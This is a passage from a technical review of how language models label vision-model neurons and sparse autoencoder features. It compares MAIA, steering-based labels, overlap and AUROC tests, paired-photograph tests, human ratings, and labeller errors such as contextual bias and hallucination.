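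Each artificial neuron is defined by a phrase such as "stripes". Grounded DINO, a detector that accepts text, draws boxes around the parts of an image that match the phrase, and SAM, a segmentation model, turns the boxes into exact outlines. The detector's confidence serves as the neuron's activation. MAIA receives a masked image that highlights the matching region, as it would for a real neuron. The phrases come from the 60,000 human descriptions of real neurons that Hernandez and colleagues collected for MILAN.

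Rott Shaham and colleagues list 88 neurons, though they give the number as 85 in their text. Of the 88, 45 respond to a single concept. Another 24 respond to either of two concepts, such as "dog or instrument", and return the average of the two confidences if both are in the picture. The other 19 are conditional. For example, the neuron written "dog|leash" highlights dogs only when the picture also contains a leash.

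The either-or neurons imitate polysemantic ones, and their top images alone may not reveal both concepts. Suppose the detector is typically 90% confident about dogs and 70% about instruments. The 15 strongest images could then all be dogs, and even a perfect labeller would answer "dogs". Images containing both would not be among the strongest either, because they would score 80%, less than a dog alone.

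The problem of the bird and the branch also arises with the conditional neurons. Every exemplar for "dog|leash" contains a dog and a leash, with the dog highlighted, so the exemplars don't show that the leash matters. MAIA can test this by generating an image of a dog without a leash. But some conditions hardly matter on ordinary photographs, where "fish|water" and "bridge|sky" will behave almost exactly like "fish" and "bridge".

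To score the labels, Rott Shaham and colleagues showed online workers the true phrase and two descriptions, and asked which description matched it better. The descriptions came from MAIA, from the older captioning model MILAN, and from eight interpretability researchers, who had the same tools as MAIA and labelled a quarter of the neurons.

| Comparison | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|
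| MAIA against MILAN | 73% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA against human experts | 53% |

MILAN clearly lost, even though the phrases came from its own training collection. The 53% is weaker evidence because it rests on only about 210 choices, from ten workers per comparison on a quarter of the neurons (about 21). That gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The published margin is a tenth of a point, which looks more like a variance than a confidence interval. MAIA and the experts did about equally well, and the data can't show that either was ahead.

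Forced choices also don't measure how often a label was right. In one example, the true phrase is "tail" and the candidates are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first wins easily, but "furry animals" would also have beaten the second. The published scores combine the three kinds of neuron. Separate scores would have been the most useful result here, because experiments should help most with the conditional and either-or neurons.

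### Labels from exemplars alone

To separate the contribution of top images from that of experiments, Rott Shaham and colleagues ran a version of MAIA that could request top images but not generate pictures. They tested it on real neurons, about 25 from each of three vision models. These neurons have no true phrase to compare a label with, so GPT-4 took each label and chose the seven picture descriptions that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least, from a pool written for that neuron. DALL-E 3, an image generator, then drew the pictures. A good label should lead to high activations on the first seven and low ones on the others.

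The table gives the average difference in activation between the two groups. Rott Shaham and colleagues identify the other two versions only by their image generator, so it is unclear whether both also had access to exemplars.

| Subject model | Exemplars only | With Stable Diffusion | With DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

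The version of MAIA that looked at exemplars scored between 64% and 89% as high as the versions that used generated pictures for ResNet-152 and DINO, but less than a quarter as high for CLIP. These scores are averages of raw activations, so a few neurons with a large range could account for much of the gap for CLIP. The DALL-E 3 column probably overstates how well that version works, because DALL-E 3 also generated the test pictures, and a label that MAIA refined on one generator's images should work especially well on other images from that generator.

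Exemplars failed most clearly on a different task, in which the researchers knew the misleading pattern in advance. They trained a small classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, such as a beach or snow. Then they took 50 of its neurons and tried to pick out those that respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier that uses only well-chosen neurons should still work when the backgrounds change.

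| Neurons used | Number | Accuracy on changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice | 22 | 70.5% on average |
| Chosen from GPT-4V's labels of the exemplars | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen from MILAN's labels of the exemplars | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

Choosing neurons by GPT-4V's labels worked no better than choosing them at random. This is because nearly every exemplar showed a breed in its usual setting, so "dog" was a natural label whether the neuron responded to the dog or to the snow. MAIA could test which by putting the same breed on a different background and seeing whether the neuron still fired. MILAN's better result may be luck, as the results of random choices varied by about 5 points.

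The comparison somewhat favours MAIA. Its prompt described the difference between a neuron that tracks a breed and one that doesn't, and listed the possible backgrounds, while GPT-4V was only asked to describe the exemplars. The dog pictures also came from a close relative of MAIA's image generator, so MAIA's test pictures resembled the training data more closely than they would have if that data had been real photographs. But rewording GPT-4V's prompt would not have added a background that was missing from the exemplars.

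Experiments can also lead to a bad label. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any exemplar had, stopped testing, and wrote a label that fitted little besides that picture.

### Why dictionary features are harder

All these known units have a short correct name, which a dictionary feature may lack. For the artificial neurons, the name also had to refer to something that Grounded DINO and SAM could find reliably. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that this rules out edge detectors and neurons for the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle tyres. Early-layer features and position features, like those that GPT-4o struggled to name in SDXL Turbo, have no counterpart in the test.

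The exemplars are also cleaner than those of dictionary features. An artificial neuron is most active where a detector is most confident, usually on a large, typical view of the object, while a dictionary feature may be most active on something odd, like an empty microscope slide.

Meissen and colleagues provide the best estimate of the difference, because they ran the same procedure on both kinds of unit. Using GPT-4.1, the same faces and random negatives, they found that labels for the trained attributes scored 85.2% and labels for dictionary features scored 65.9%. Labelling mistakes may not explain the whole 19-point gap, because some of the features may be messy. Without true names for the features, nobody can calculate what the best possible labels would score.

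MAIA matched human experts at labelling artificial neurons but did worse than them on real ones. To test the labels for real neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave people a label and asked them to pick which of four sets of photographs strongly activated the neuron. People were right 70% to 85% of the time with the experts' labels, depending on the subject model, and 65% to 79% of the time with MAIA's. The experts' labels did better for all three models, by 14 points for DINO.

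A later rerun was less favourable still. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave MAIA the newer GPT-4o and had it label 200 real neurons, half from a ResNet-50 and half from a vision transformer. On the first attempt it returned no description for about 10 of the ResNet neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons. Online workers then marked which images showed the labelled concept, and the researchers correlated their answers with the neurons' activations. The correlation averaged 0.12 for MAIA's labels and 0.19 for those of the best of the five methods, which picks one concept from a fixed list.

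Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA and similar methods concentrate on a neuron's strongest images and so write labels too specific for its weaker responses. They expect such methods to do better on dictionary features, which are less often polysemantic than neurons. If they are right, these methods should label dictionary features better than real neurons but worse than artificial ones. Labelling dictionary features by experiment would be expensive, however. The rerun cost 65 cents per neuron for ResNet-50 and $1.16 for the transformer. At those rates, labelling a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost about $85,000 to $152,000.

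The results on known units are therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the accuracy of the labeller and procedure that produced them. If GPT-4.1 misnames two of 14 attributes that have obvious names, it will probably misname a larger share of dictionary features, many of which have no obvious name. A different labeller or procedure could have a higher limit. GPT-4V's three identical shark labels date from 2024, and a newer labeller, or GPT-4V shown a few other sharks for contrast, might well have written "hammerhead".

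## Testing labels on further images

Most dictionary features have no known correct name, so researchers judge a label by what it predicts. A correct label should predict where in an image the feature is active and which new images will activate it. The detection score from the controlled comparisons uses a judge model to test the second prediction. Other teams have tested labels with segmentation, generated pictures, pairs of similar photographs and paid raters, and these tests don't always favour the same labels.

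### Overlap with the active region

If a feature responds to train tracks, it should be active on the patches that show train tracks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 5,000 features they labelled in LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They passed each shortened label to a detector and a segmentation model, which together marked everything in the image that fit the label. They then compared the marked area $M$ with the area $A$ where the feature was active:

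$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M \cup A|}$$

The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If the label covers 100 patches and the feature is active on 60, with 40 patches in common, the score is 40/120, or 0.33.

The labels averaged 0.20, forty times the 0.005 for random images, but that baseline is very easy to beat. Only 256 of the 131,072 features can be active on any patch, so the average feature is active on about one of the 576 patches in a random image, and almost any label would score close to zero on such images.

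A fairer baseline would be a wrong label on images that do activate the feature. Ferrando and colleagues tried this on 1,000 features from Gemma 3's vision encoder, with labels they had generated from random or mismatched directions. These unrelated labels scored 0.14 to 0.15, while labels from exemplars scored 0.21. The unrelated labels may score this high because a vague label can lead the segmentation model to mark most of the picture. If the feature is active on 15% of the patches, marking everything scores 0.15. The two teams studied different models, but the result suggests that much of Zhang and colleagues' 0.20 could come from labels that barely describe the feature.

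Zhang and colleagues also appear to score each label on the same five images the labeller was given, so a label that fits only those five would still score well. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this by taking the top five images from a separate test set.

Correct labels can score badly too. If a feature is active on only 10 patches of a zebra crossing that covers 100, the label "zebra crossing" scores 0.10. Zhang and colleagues found several labels with low overlap that still described the active region correctly.

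The test can help distinguish between objects in the same image. Birds and branches usually occupy different patches, so the label "bird" should score badly on a feature that responds to branches. The test can't separate two properties of the same patches, such as the colour and texture of a wing.

Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to measure the similarity between each label and its images, and asked two experts to check 60 of the labels. A language model sorted the labels by type of concept, and the table gives the results for each type, with CLIP similarity multiplied by 100.

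| Type of concept | Overlap | CLIP similarity, random images | CLIP similarity, top images | Experts' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 18.1 | 24.4 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 18.2 | 24.0 | 0.85 |
| Part | 0.21 | 18.1 | 23.5 | 0.60 |
| Material | 0.39 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 0.95 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 0.80 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.20 | 18.2 | 23.6 | 0.75 |

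The top images scored 6.3 points higher than random ones for scene labels, but only 0.7 points higher for colour labels. Either the colour labels are worse or CLIP is bad at scoring them, and the similarity score can't show which. A colour word also fits part of almost any photograph, which may be why colour labels have the highest score on random images.

GPT-4o judged 600 labels and found 89% of them consistent with the active regions. The experts judged 60 and found 75% consistent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap was widest for colours and parts. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the colour labels and the experts accepted 60%, though the experts judged only about ten. A team that relied on GPT-4o alone would probably overestimate the quality of its labels.

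Averages from different dictionaries are also hard to compare. When Zhang and colleagues trained another SAE on the same layer and checked 100 of its features, the overlap was 0.31 instead of 0.20.

### Pictures generated from the label

In their main test, Ferrando and colleagues use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate several images from the label, then run the subject model on these and an equal number of random ImageNet photographs. They score the label by AUROC, the probability that a generated image activates the feature more than a random photograph does. This is close to Hoang and colleagues' definition of the best label, except that the images containing the concept are generated.

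In the earlier comparison, heatmap labels beat mask labels on this test, scoring 0.79 against 0.72 for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder. The unrelated labels scored 0.44 to 0.45. This test therefore separates real labels from unrelated ones much more clearly than overlap does.

#### Activating the feature while the labeller looks

Ferrando and colleagues also used the test to evaluate a new labelling method. Because their labeller contains the vision encoder under study, they can switch on a feature inside the encoder while the labeller looks at a picture. This is called steering. At every position $j$ in the chosen layer, they add the feature's direction $d_i$ to the activation vector $h_j$:

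$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, d_i$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength and was chosen using 500 features. In the simplest version, the picture is plain white and the prompt asks for a description of the highlighted element. A white picture contains nothing to describe, so the description should reflect the added feature.

The combined version gives the labeller the five exemplars and adds the feature's direction while the encoder processes them. If the exemplars show birds on branches and the feature responds to branches, adding the direction should make the branches stand out more in the vectors that reach the language model. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

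| Subject model and layer | Steering only | Exemplars, masks | Exemplars, heatmaps | Both, masks | Both, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |

Adding steering to the exemplars helped by 0.03 to 0.07 in every case. It takes almost no extra computation, because the labeller processes the same images either way. In Gemma 3's middle layer, though, replacing masks with heatmaps helped as much as steering.

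The method works only if the labeller contains the subject model and the team can change its internal activity. This rules out commercial labellers such as GPT-4.1, and also subject models like DINOv3 unless someone first connects them to a language model.

Steering alone gave the worst labels on this test. A steered model's fluent description of a white picture proves little by itself, because a model can describe things that aren't there even without steering. When Ferrando and colleagues showed the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a white picture without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight. The two smaller versions correctly reported a blank picture.

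Still, steering picked up some features that are hard to name from photographs, such as one for blurred backgrounds that suggest depth and one for converging lines. Steering labels can also help check exemplar labels, since the closer an exemplar label was in meaning to the steering label for the same feature, the better it scored on generated pictures. A team could look at where the two labels disagree to decide which ones to inspect by hand.

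#### What a generator adds

Image generators learn from photographs which things usually appear together, so a generator prompted for a bird may well put it on a branch. A feature for branches that was wrongly labelled "bird" would then fire on the image, and the label would pass the test.

The test also scores overly narrow labels too highly. Suppose a feature responds equally to all birds, which appear in 6% of photographs, and the label is "hen", which fits 0.1% of them. Every generated image of a hen activates the feature more strongly than the 94% of photographs without a bird and as strongly as the 6% with one, so the AUROC is 0.94 + 0.06/2 = 0.97. The correct label, "bird", also scores 0.97.

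A correlation across all photographs does distinguish the two. It runs from −1 to 1 and compares the activation on each photograph with whether the label applies. "Bird" scores 1, while "hen" scores

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.001 \times 0.94}{0.06 \times 0.999}} \approx 0.13$$

because the label misses nearly all the photographs that activate the feature.

Something similar may be happening in *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a method that searches for labels by trial and error, without exemplar grids. A language model proposes a label, the image generator SDXL generates five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a broader label, LINE keeps the label with the highest score. On a benchmark that also uses generated pictures, its labels had average AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the subject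 model.

Zaigrajew and colleagues then had SigLIP rate how well each label fits real photographs, and correlated the ratings with the neurons' activations. The average correlations were only 0.03 to 0.08. SigLIP's ratings are noisy, so low correlations don't prove that the labels are bad, but the methods also ranked differently on the two tests. On a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places, *LINE* scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect, the older method that captions each top image separately, on generated pictures (0.94 to 0.84) but lower on real photographs (0.036 to 0.057).

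The search and the benchmark both used SDXL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched the search to another generator, FLUX, the benchmark scores fell, though they stayed above those of the other methods. The correlations on real photographs were about the same with either generator. So part of the original advantage on the benchmark probably came from using the same generator for both the search and the benchmark. MAIA's results with DALL-E 3 have the same problem.

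### Choosing between two similar photographs

Testing a label on random photographs is easy, because even a vague label can work. "Animal" would help pick out a bird from photographs of cars and kitchens, but not tell one bird from another. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by pairing photographs that look alike. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, is given a label and two photographs and has to pick the one that activates the feature more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

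The photographs came from two bird collections (NABirds and CUB), a collection of cars, and ImageNet. The subject models were DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, each with dictionaries of 16,384 features. For each combination of model and image collection, Gu and colleagues picked 1,000 features at random from those that met their conditions and made five pairs for each feature.

By the subject model's measure, the two photographs in a pair had to be more alike than 99% of random pairs. The feature's activation on one had to be less than 15% of its activation on the other, and the stronger activation had to rank above the 85th percentile. The activations therefore made the right answer clear, while general differences between the photographs offered little help in finding it.

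GPT-5.6-Terra also wrote the labels. Given the top photographs with a colour overlay on the active patches, it described the feature in one concise sentence. Gu and colleagues then repeated the test, giving the model the example photographs instead of labels. In the table, the low images are those on which the feature is least active, and the reconstructions are versions of the top photographs in which the researchers turned the feature down or up.

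| Photographs and subject model | Label | Top images | Top and low images | Top and low images, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
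| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 73.9% |

A model would score 62.8% if it knew the answer for about a quarter of the pairs and guessed the rest. For ImageNet with DINOv3, it would need to know the answer for nearly half the pairs to match the reported score. ImageNet covers many kinds of things, so even a similar pair may differ in something easy to name, while two similar birds may differ only in the brightness of their tail feathers.

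These scores are lower than Ferrando and colleagues' AUROC of 0.79, which is also a probability of ranking two images correctly. Gu and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, so their lower scores don't mean that their labels were worse.

#### How much a short label loses

On birds and cars, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 1.2 to 5.9 points higher when given the top photographs than when given the label it had written from them. The photographs therefore contain useful information that the label leaves out. On ImageNet, the label scored less than one point lower than the photographs, perhaps because a short sentence is enough to describe features like "dog's ear".

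The jump from 62.8% to 73.0% on NABirds overstates the loss, though. The labeller hadn't seen the low images when it wrote the label. Gu and colleagues made a fairer comparison on a separate sample of 200 features, with labels written from each set of images:

| Images available | Label written from them | Images themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top, reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
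| Top and low | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| Top and low, reconstructions | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Adding low images improved the labels by 4.4 points, while reducing the top and low images to a sentence made the labels 2.1 points worse. So in this sample, leaving out the contrasting images hurt the labels more than the one-sentence format did. Most features are inactive on most photographs, so the low images are probably much like the random inactive images that helped GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B in Meissen and colleagues' comparison.

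When reconstructions were added, the loss from using a sentence instead of the pictures rose to 5.8 points. Reconstructions can resolve ambiguities that the top and low images leave. In one example, the top photographs suggested a feature for pale tail feathers, but it could also have been for the pose of the tail or for birds in flight. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter without changing the pose. The reconstructions helped when the model saw the pictures, but they didn't improve the labels once the labeller had low images. A longer label might have kept more of the information they added.

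The reconstructions aren't fully reliable either. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back through the subject model, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

Small differences in these tables may be due to chance. With NABirds, DINOv3 and the top images, accuracy was 66.3% in the main sample, 63.4% in the sample of 200 and 70.6% in a second sample of 200. Comparisons within one sample are more reliable, because every method is tested on the same pairs. In the second sample of 200, accuracy was 70.6% when coloured overlays marked the active region and 67.0% when outlines did, so the marking mattered about as much as the choice between a label and its photographs.

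The selection of features also limits the results. Gu and colleagues left out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, which would remove most features for branches or water in bird photographs. They also left out features with fewer than five suitable pairs. Since GPT-5.6-Terra both wrote and used the labels, the test doesn't measure how well another model or a person would understand them.

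### Ratings by people across the whole activation range

Earlier studies asked online workers whether a label fit a neuron's top images. Their answers can't show whether the label also fits thousands of images that don't activate the neuron, or whether it describes the images that activate it more weakly. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The label "hen" scored 0.13 on this measure.

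Rating every image three times would cost about $600 for a single label. A random sample would be cheaper but would often contain no examples of a rare concept. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP to guess which images show the concept, and sampled image $i$ with a probability roughly proportional to

$$\left|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i\right|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the activation and $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's guess, both measured as distances from their averages. Images on which either number is far from average are more likely to enter the sample. The calculation then gives these images less weight to correct for having picked them so often. In the team's trials, this needed about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling for the same accuracy.

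When a concept is rare, raters can wrongly mark far more images than they correctly mark. In a trial with five neurons that had clear meanings, workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 43 images and wrongly mark about 6,500.

To reduce this problem, the researchers calculate the probability that the concept is really present, given the answers. Suppose they start with a probability of 1% and two workers both say yes. The new probability is

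$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

The concept is still more likely to be absent. If a SigLIP estimate of 50% replaces the 1% starting probability, the same two answers raise the probability to 98%. This makes better use of the ratings, but the result then depends partly on SigLIP.

The final study covered five labelling methods on 200 neurons. It used 90 images and two workers for each label, at a cost of 72 cents per label. The table gives the average correlation when every image has a starting probability of 1% and when SigLIP's guesses are used as the starting probabilities.

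| Method | ResNet-50, 1% | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Vision transformer, 1% | Vision transformer, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA with GPT-4o | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations, which picks one concept from a fixed list, came first in every column, but the data can't firmly establish that it was the best. It uses SigLIP to pick the concept, so the SigLIP columns may favour it. With the 1% starting probability, it led the next method by only 0.02 to 0.03, and each average has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02.

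The two methods that write free-form labels from top images, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better overall than the older methods. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five methods that fits its label to the whole range of activations, which may help it avoid labels as narrow as "hen".

Oikarinen and colleagues first ranked the methods with SigLIP alone, and report that the human ratings produced the same order. This is true for the vision transformer, but for ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth to second when SigLIP's guesses were left out. SigLIP may therefore be good enough to find clearly bad methods, but not to rank similar ones.

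This study tested only neurons, so labels for dictionary features might do better. Online workers also couldn't reliably judge a label for, say, a type of tumour cell, so specialist labels would need expert raters, who cost much more.

### Disagreement among measures

The choice of test can change which labelling method seems best. In the later layer of Gemma 3, steering alone had the highest overlap, 0.204, but the lowest AUROC. Ferrando and colleagues nonetheless write that combining steering with exemplars was best on every measure in every layer. In the earlier comparison of masks and heatmaps, the best method also differed between overlap and AUROC.

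CLIP similarity and overlap barely differ between sets of labels that a harder test can tell apart. Gu and colleagues used both measures to score labels written from each of their four sets of images. Accuracy on similar pairs had ranged from 62.9% to 67.3%, but CLIP similarity stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, and overlap between 0.232 and 0.248. The researchers suggest that CLIP and the detector don't recognise the fine details that distinguish one bird from another. If so, a team could improve its labels considerably without changing either score.

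Chiaburu and colleagues looked for disagreement on a larger scale, using 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three vision models and three image collections. For up to 200 features per SAE, they tested how well a written explanation of the feature predicts its activations on ten new images, five strongly activating and five random. They compared the result with Pach and colleagues' similarity score, which is high when a feature's strongest images resemble one another, and with measures of the SAE's internal structure.

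The SAE with the best similarity score, 0.106, had a prediction score of only 0.16, and the one with the best prediction score, 0.43, had a similarity score of 0.001. Across all 27 SAEs, the correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.33. With so few SAEs, this could be chance, but one would expect a strong positive correlation if both measured the same thing.

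Whether SAE features score better than neurons depends on which of the two measures is used. In each of four DINOv2 layers, neurons had the higher similarity score and SAE features had the higher prediction score. In the earliest layer, the difference in prediction score was negligible, and the neuron average excluded 181 cases in which the real and predicted activations were all zero.

This is weaker evidence about image-based labels than it may appear, because Chiaburu and colleagues' labels came from captions. LLaVA 1.5 captioned 16 patches per image, and Gemma 4 12B wrote the labels and predicted the activations without access to the images. A low score could mean that the feature is messy or that the captions left out what it responds to. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that newer models could work directly from the images.

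The captions did carry some information, since the prediction score fell from 0.35 to about zero when the researchers shuffled them among patches. The researchers also compared Gemma's predictions with those of 16 people, who saw the actual images. Images that were easy for people tended to be easy for Gemma, with a correlation of 0.62. But this correlation comes from 14 images and two features, one for branches and one for water, and the true value could plausibly be between 0.13 and 0.87.

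Some disagreement between the similarity and prediction scores is reasonable even with perfect measurements. The similarity score doesn't involve a label, so a clean feature with a bad label should score well on similarity and badly on prediction. A feature for the colour red might do the reverse, because its top images could show a bus, a rose and a fire hydrant, which look quite different, but the label "red" would predict its activations well.

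The tests have different weaknesses, so a label that passes two of them is more believable than one that passes only one. For example, "bird" might pass the generated-picture test for a branch feature, but it should fail the overlap test. Ferrando and colleagues used both tests to filter a map of Gemma 3's features. For each of 7,690 live features, they used all their measures to rank three labels, made from exemplars, steering or both, and kept the best. They then dropped every feature whose label had an overlap below 0.2 or whose generated pictures activated it too weakly. About 5,000 features remained, so the top-ranked label failed at least one of the two tests for roughly a third of the features. Unrelated labels had an average overlap of 0.14 to 0.15, so the 0.2 threshold isn't strict, and some of the labels that passed are probably wrong.

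## What the labeller fails to see

A label can be wrong because the labeller misread the images it was shown, or because those images did not contain enough information to identify what the neuron or feature responds to. A more capable labeller would fix the first problem but not the second. This matters when deciding whether to pay for a better labeller or collect different images.

### Naming the animal instead of its surroundings

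Ferrando and colleagues use the term contextual bias for mistakes such as labelling a branch feature "bird". They looked for it by comparing two labels for each feature, one written from exemplars and one from steering with a blank picture. For one feature, the exemplar label described a bird perched among blossoms, while the steering label described a dense cluster of thin branches with small berries.

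The comparison covers the 300 features for which the steering and exemplar labels differed most in how well they matched the active region. Gemma 3 27B sorted every label into "background", "animal" or "other". The table counts the features whose steering label was sorted into "background" and whose exemplar label was sorted into "animal".

| Subject model and display | Exemplars only | Exemplars and steering together |
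|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, masks | 23 (7.7%) | 12 (4.0%) |
| Gemma 3, heatmaps | 125 (printed as 47.7%) | 116 (38.7%) |
| InternVL3, masks | 19 (6.3%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| InternVL3, heatmaps | 125 (41.7%) | 117 (39.0%) |

The entry for Gemma 3 with heatmaps lists both 125 of 300 features and 47.7%, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, and 47.7% would be 143 features. InternVL3 has the same count of 125, so one of the numbers may be a copying error. The share is above 40% either way.

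Ferrando and colleagues chose the features where the methods disagreed most, so none of these percentages is an error rate for a whole dictionary. The 300 features are about 4% of the 7,690 live ones in Gemma 3's dictionary. If the bias occurred nowhere else, 125 cases would be 1.6% of the live features. The true share is probably higher, but the audit can't show by how much.

The audit also treats the steering label as correct. Ferrando and colleagues inspected the features by hand and found that steering often described the background accurately, but they give no count. A broad label such as "foliage" can match a large active region well without being specific.

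Heatmaps led to five or six times as many animal labels as masks, probably because a mask hides the bird while a heatmap leaves it in full view. The labeller named the animal even though green patches marked the element to describe and the prompt included an explanation of them. Using masks or a better labeller could fix most of these errors. Adding steering to the heatmaps removed only eight or nine of them.

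This complicates the earlier finding that heatmap labels did better than mask labels on generated pictures, since a biased label can pass that test.

Masks may still leave a clue, because a bird-shaped hole in a picture of branches suggests a bird. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Ye-Bin and others removed common objects from their usual scenes and found that models often still reported the missing objects.

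Without masks or heatmaps, as with features computed from the CLS token, exemplars that all contain both a bird and a branch don't show which of the two activates the feature. A better labeller wouldn't help, but pictures of birds without branches would.

### Describing what is not there

Steering avoids contextual bias by removing the photographs, but a labeller may then describe something it has invented. The largest Gemma 3, for example, reported a bird when shown a white picture without steering. Ferrando and colleagues' prompt encourages such answers. They tell the labeller that the image highlights a visual or semantic element, require an answer that begins "The highlighted element in the image is a", and give it no way to report that nothing is there.

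Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the unnatural input may be the cause. The two smaller versions correctly reported white space, but one printed answer per model is too few to show that larger models hallucinate more. Not all steering labels are hallucinated, since pictures generated from them activated the feature at an average of 0.353, compared with 0.008 for labels from random directions.

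*Multimodal Needle in a Haystack* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence that models report absent things. The researchers tiled everyday photographs into a square grid, gave the model a caption, and asked for the row and column of the matching picture, or −1 if there was none. When no picture matched, GPT-4o correctly answered −1 91.9% of the time with 4 pictures, 61.6% with 16 and 3.1% with 64. GPT-4V's results were 93.0%, 52.7% and 3.4%.

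Claude 3 Opus was close to guessing in the largest grid. It rejected 51.1% of the unmatched captions, but also about 44% of the matching ones. These results are a reason to be cautious about packing a judge's test images into grids to save money. No one appears to have published scores for 2026 models on this test.

Newer models differ widely in how readily they report that they can't see something. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested this by blurring parts of scientific figures and asking about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported uncertainty in 71% of cases and was the only model to do so consistently. GPT-5.2 wrote the best descriptions but ranked fourth at reporting when it couldn't see something. A team that picks its labeller by the quality of its descriptions may therefore get one that rarely declines to label what it can't see.

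A labeller's stated reasons don't prove that its label is right, either. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 beat young adults at telling artificial portraits from real ones, but that the visual cues the models cited tended to fit their verdicts whether or not the verdicts were right. Surkov and colleagues have GPT-4o write out its reasoning before each label, and that reasoning may likewise justify the label rather than record what is in the pictures.

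When the labeller describes things that a white picture doesn't show, the mistake is in the labelling, not the picture. A better labeller could fix this, and so might a prompt that allows the labeller to decline. A team can measure the problem by adding fake units to a labelling run, with blank or randomly chosen pictures as exemplars, and counting how many get a confident label. Labelling 200 fake units with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $9, at 4.4 cents per feature. Random pictures sometimes have something in common, so a few of these labels may be legitimate.

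### Properties in the same place

Masks can't separate two properties of the same patches. Gu and colleagues show two dictionary features with nearly identical top images and active regions, even though one represents whether a pattern is present and the other represents how dense it is.

If two features had exactly the same exemplars and overlays, the labeller would have no basis for giving them different labels. However capable the labeller was, a specific label could be right for only one of them.

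Weaker exemplars can sometimes help. Suppose one feature responds to the presence of spots and another to their density:

| Image | Presence feature | Density feature |
|---|---|---|
| No spots | 0 | 0 |
| A few spots | 7 | 2 |
| Many spots | 8 | 8 |

The heavily spotted images activate both features most strongly. A series of example images with rising activation, like the one Surkov and colleagues use, would distinguish the features because the lightly spotted image would be near the top of the range for one and near the bottom for the other. But if two properties always occur together in the image collection, no selection of its photographs can separate them.

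Gu and colleagues therefore change the feature itself and turn the result back into a picture. At each patch $p$, they multiply the activation $z_{p,k}$ of feature $k$ by a factor $\gamma$, which changes the patch's vector $h_p$ to

$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

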